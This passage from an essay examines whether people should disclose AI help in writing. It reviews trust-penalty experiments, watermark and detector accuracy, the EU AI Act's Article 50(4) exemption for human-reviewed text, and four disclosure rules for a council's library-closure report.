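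A separate group of 786 people then rated six texts each, from one to five stars. The researchers told about half of them how the writers had used AI and told the rest nothing. Ratings hardly changed for texts that people had written alone. When ChatGPT had written the first draft, readers who knew this rated both essays and stories lower. They also disagreed more about a given text's quality, and those who were confident writers tended to lower their ratings more.

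The comparison is convincing because both groups rated texts from the same pool. But a lower rating doesn't necessarily show prejudice. Readers also decided which writers to shortlist for a bonus, and they could reasonably favour someone who did more of the writing. If they were judging only whether an essay was well organised, though, knowing about ChatGPT shouldn't have mattered.

In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments on trust in people who disclose using AI, with more than 5,000 participants and tasks from communications to data analysis and art. Participants consistently trusted those people, who included supervisors, subordinates and professors, less than people who said nothing about AI. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned he had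 used AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when it disclosed AI use in its advertising, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%.

Schilke and Reimann attribute most of this to legitimacy, meaning that participants felt the person hadn't done the work in the accepted way. They found that people still lost trust when the disclosure was worded differently, when a rule required it, and when participants already knew about the AI use. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

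The findings about rules and prior knowledge give reason to doubt that open disclosure will quickly become harmless. But these experiments measured attitudes to AI in or before early 2025, when fewer people used it and the models were much worse. In an article on the University of Arizona site, the researchers say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

Testing Lessig's argument requires comparing AI help with human help. In Schilke and Reimann's grading experiment, participants trusted a professor less if he disclosed using AI than if he disclosed help from a human teaching assistant. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants in total. In one, participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than employees who got similar help from another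 source. This supports Lessig's complaint that people apply a double standard. In a hiring experiment, people who rarely used AI avoided candidates who used it, while frequent users preferred them. If that pattern holds generally, the penalty should shrink as more people use AI.

### Why hide it?

Schilke and Reimann also found that people lost more trust when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. Whether disclosure is the sensible choice therefore depends on the chance of being caught.

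Suppose that a person loses *d* units of trust by disclosing AI use and *e* units if somebody else exposes it, and that the chance of exposure is *p*. Staying silent then reduces trust by *p × e* units on average, so a person who cares only about being trusted will stay silent whenever *p* is less than *d/e*. That threshold is two thirds if exposure loses one and a half times as much trust as disclosure, and still one third if it loses three times as much.

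An institution can add a punishment for not disclosing, but it would have to be harsh. If only one hidden use in 20 is discovered, an entirely selfish person will disclose only if the total harm to them from being exposed is more than 20 times the harm from disclosing. Most people aren't that selfish, and many would disclose because a rule required it. The rule would then reduce trust only in the people honest enough to follow it.

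*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (Fang and Lee, 2025) lists factors from earlier research that might affect this choice, including how much effort the writer made, whether readers could detect the AI, what the penalties are, and whether other writers disclose. Fang and Lee did not run a new experiment, and they say that researchers know little about how these factors work together. They also report that writers are far less likely to credit AI than a human collaborator. One of the two studies they cite for this is Draxler and colleagues' postcard research, whose direct comparison with a human ghostwriter is weaker evidence than it appears to be.

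If few people disclose help, others conclude that they don't have to either. Ye calls the result a "dark forest of effort", in which workers hide how they work and see only each other's finished products. A newsroom where everyone hides AI use can't discuss which uses are safe. A reporter there may have a model summarise court documents without knowing that a colleague has caught it making mistakes. Ye recommends letting people disclose help without automatically losing credit.

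### Could software catch the people who stay silent?

Detection tools look for statistical traces in a text. The most reliable kind is a watermark, which the developer adds deliberately. An AI model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, from several likely ones. A developer can make the model very slightly more likely to choose some of them, as Masnick (2026) explains in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*. If these choices follow a secret pattern, anyone with the key to that pattern can check how often a text matches it.

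Suppose a watermark's pattern covers half of the possible words at each step. In 200 words, a human writer would match it about 100 times, while a model that favours the pattern 60% of the time would match it about 120 times. A human would reach 120 by chance only about three times in a thousand. Watermarks don't work well on short messages because in a text of 50 words, the model would match the pattern about 30 times, and a human would do the same by chance about one time in ten.

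In August 2026, Anthropic explained how it would mark Claude's text. Google seems to have been doing something similar with Gemini, according to Masnick. Some customers complained that the marking would make the writing worse, but Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected this claim.

People can still easily avoid a watermark by rewording the text or using a model that doesn't add one. The law firm Slaughter and May similarly says that a determined person may strip the marks from fake images and videos and spread the fakes widely. Masnick argues that the burden will fall mostly on people who use AI properly.

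Even a perfect watermark would show only who supplied the wording, so it may mislead readers who want to know who did the thinking. A tenant who writes her own letter and asks a model to make it more polite may end up with a watermarked letter, while a consultant who takes his whole argument from a model and rewrites it in his own words will produce a text with no watermark.

Other detectors rely on writing style instead of a watermark. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 employees have broken a disclosure rule, and that a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would correctly flag 40 people and wrongly flag 19, so nearly a third of the accused would be innocent. A manager could ask someone about a report because of the result, but it would be unfair to punish anyone on that evidence alone. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that an EU code of practice leaves this kind of detection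 optional for now, because the available tools aren't good enough to meet the law's standards.

### The European exemption for reviewed text

A European Union rule treats AI help partly like help from human staff. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires people who publish AI-generated or AI-altered text meant to inform the public on a matter of public interest to label it. They don't have to label it if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

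The duty covers organisations and professionals, but not people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) interpret "public interest" broadly. Under them, the duty covers a newspaper's AI-written summary of an article about a town council's decision and a weather service's AI-written storm warning. It does not cover fantasy novels, a consultant's advice to a client or private letters, so the tenant writing to her landlord has nothing to label.

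According to the European Commission (2026), the exemption applies only if the reviewer has relevant knowledge and professional judgement, deliberately examines the substance, and at least checks the facts. An editor must have the authority to change or reject the text. A spelling check, a quick sign-off, or a review by another AI system doesn't count. If someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the review, the exemption no longer applies. An editor who approves an article and then has a model shorten it must presumably review it again or add a label.

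Article 50(4) comes fairly close to giving AI users the privilege Lessig wants, provided they do what a responsible person with staff would do. A publisher doesn't have to disclose the AI if a competent person has checked the text and somebody takes responsibility for it. The rule is still stricter about AI than about people, since a newspaper can print an aide's draft unread without a label. That difference is reasonable, because an aide has at least thought about what he wrote, and no newspaper has enough aides to publish thousands of unread articles a day.

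But readers can't tell whether the publisher qualifies for the exemption. An unlabelled article may have been written entirely by people, drafted by AI and carefully checked by an editor, or published in breach of the law. The exemption also doesn't depend on whose interests shaped the text. The guidelines mention academic peer review as an example of human review, so an AI-drafted article promoting a company's drug could go unlabelled if it passed peer review. Any requirement that the author disclose the company's money would have to come from other rules.

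#### What must publishers keep on file?

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* suggests how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and around 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss. Signatories that use the exemption must have a policy for human review and say who holds editorial responsibility, but they don't have to document how they reviewed each text. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that news organisations and other media services can rely on their existing editorial procedures.

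The Swedish Union of Journalists and Norwegian Union of Journalists objected in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026) that the documentation requirements in an early draft would be hard to follow and could threaten press freedom. Their concern about press freedom was reasonable, because officials who can demand a record of every editorial decision might learn about unpublished stories or confidential sources. But without such records, it's hard to prove that an editor only skimmed an article.

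Detailed records may also be impractical. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) argues that in AI fact-checking systems, once editors have revised a text repeatedly, nobody can reliably trace which parts came from the model. A publisher could much more easily record who approved the final version and what they checked.

#### Did the 2026 amendment delay the rule?

The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendment gave some AI developers more time, but only for a separate duty under Article 50(2) to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. Systems already on the market by 2 August had until 2 December to comply (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Developers have until February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Publishers don't have to label texts they published before August. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide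 turnover, whichever is higher.

### Four possible rules

Suppose a town council wants to close a library, and an official has an AI model draft the public report. She checks the visitor figures, rewrites the recommendation and gets her manager's approval. The council could follow any of four rules on disclosing the AI's help.

| Rule | What residents can find out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Who answers for the report | They may wrongly assume that an official wrote it all |
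| Disclosure of the practice | How the council generally uses and checks AI | They can't tell what AI did for this report |
| Disclosure in the document | What AI did for this report | They may distrust sound work |
| Records kept for inspection | Nothing directly, but an auditor or court can investigate | Somebody with access has to ask |

Not disclosing AI help is fine for routine notices about opening hours. It is harder to defend for the closure report, because residents may take its careful prose as a sign that somebody spent weeks studying their library. They can still challenge the figures, and the council has to respond no matter who wrote them. But if the council never mentions AI, the public can't adapt to its use the way Lessig says people have adapted to the use of staff.

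*Disclosure of the practice* gives residents a chance to adapt. For example, in *An Update On How I Use AI To Help With Techdirt* (Masnick, 2026), Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, tells readers that he writes the articles himself and has used an AI tool he trained on his own style to suggest improvements. He also tried a five-tier rating scheme, which put him in the "automation" tier. He thought this was technically accurate but that readers would learn very little from it.

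A council could publish a similar page that covers its human staff and consultants as well as AI. This would be cheap, and no official would have to risk her reputation by being the first to admit using AI. Trust might still fall, since Schilke and Reimann found that it did even when people already knew about the AI. But if every council had to publish such a page, residents would have less reason to single out the honest ones. The page would need regular updates, and it would mislead residents if officials stopped doing the checks it described.

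*Disclosure in the document* is worthwhile when the audience relies on the named person to have done the work herself. Students should say how they used AI in an essay, and many journals already require authors to do so. The note should be specific, as in "AI drafted this report from last year's figures, and an official checked them against the library's records." A vague note such as "AI may have been used" is nearly useless to a resident.

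A note like this would be sensible in the library report, but less important than the council's reasons for closing the library. If the official had published the draft without checking it, residents would have a much stronger claim to know. Article 50(4) would then require a council in the EU to label it as AI-generated.

*Keeping records* suits decisions that people may later challenge. The council could save the model's draft, the sources it used, and a short note by the official on what she checked and changed. If a resident claimed in court that nobody had considered disabled visitors, a judge could look at these records. The council wouldn't have to publish its officials' private discussions. The same rule could apply to a draft by a junior employee.

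Such records are less useful to people who can't afford to go to court, so an auditor should check a sample without waiting for a complaint. The council should also keep the records short, because Ye warns that logging can lead people to hide their AI use. The official might write the next report on her own phone if she thought her manager would count her prompts to judge how hard she was working.

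The council could sensibly combine a public page with short records, and add a note to a report when AI did most of the work or when readers would otherwise credit someone with work she didn't do. It should apply the same standard to help from people. If a consultant who wrote the first draft of the library report also works for a developer hoping to buy the building, residents need to know that far more than whether AI was used.
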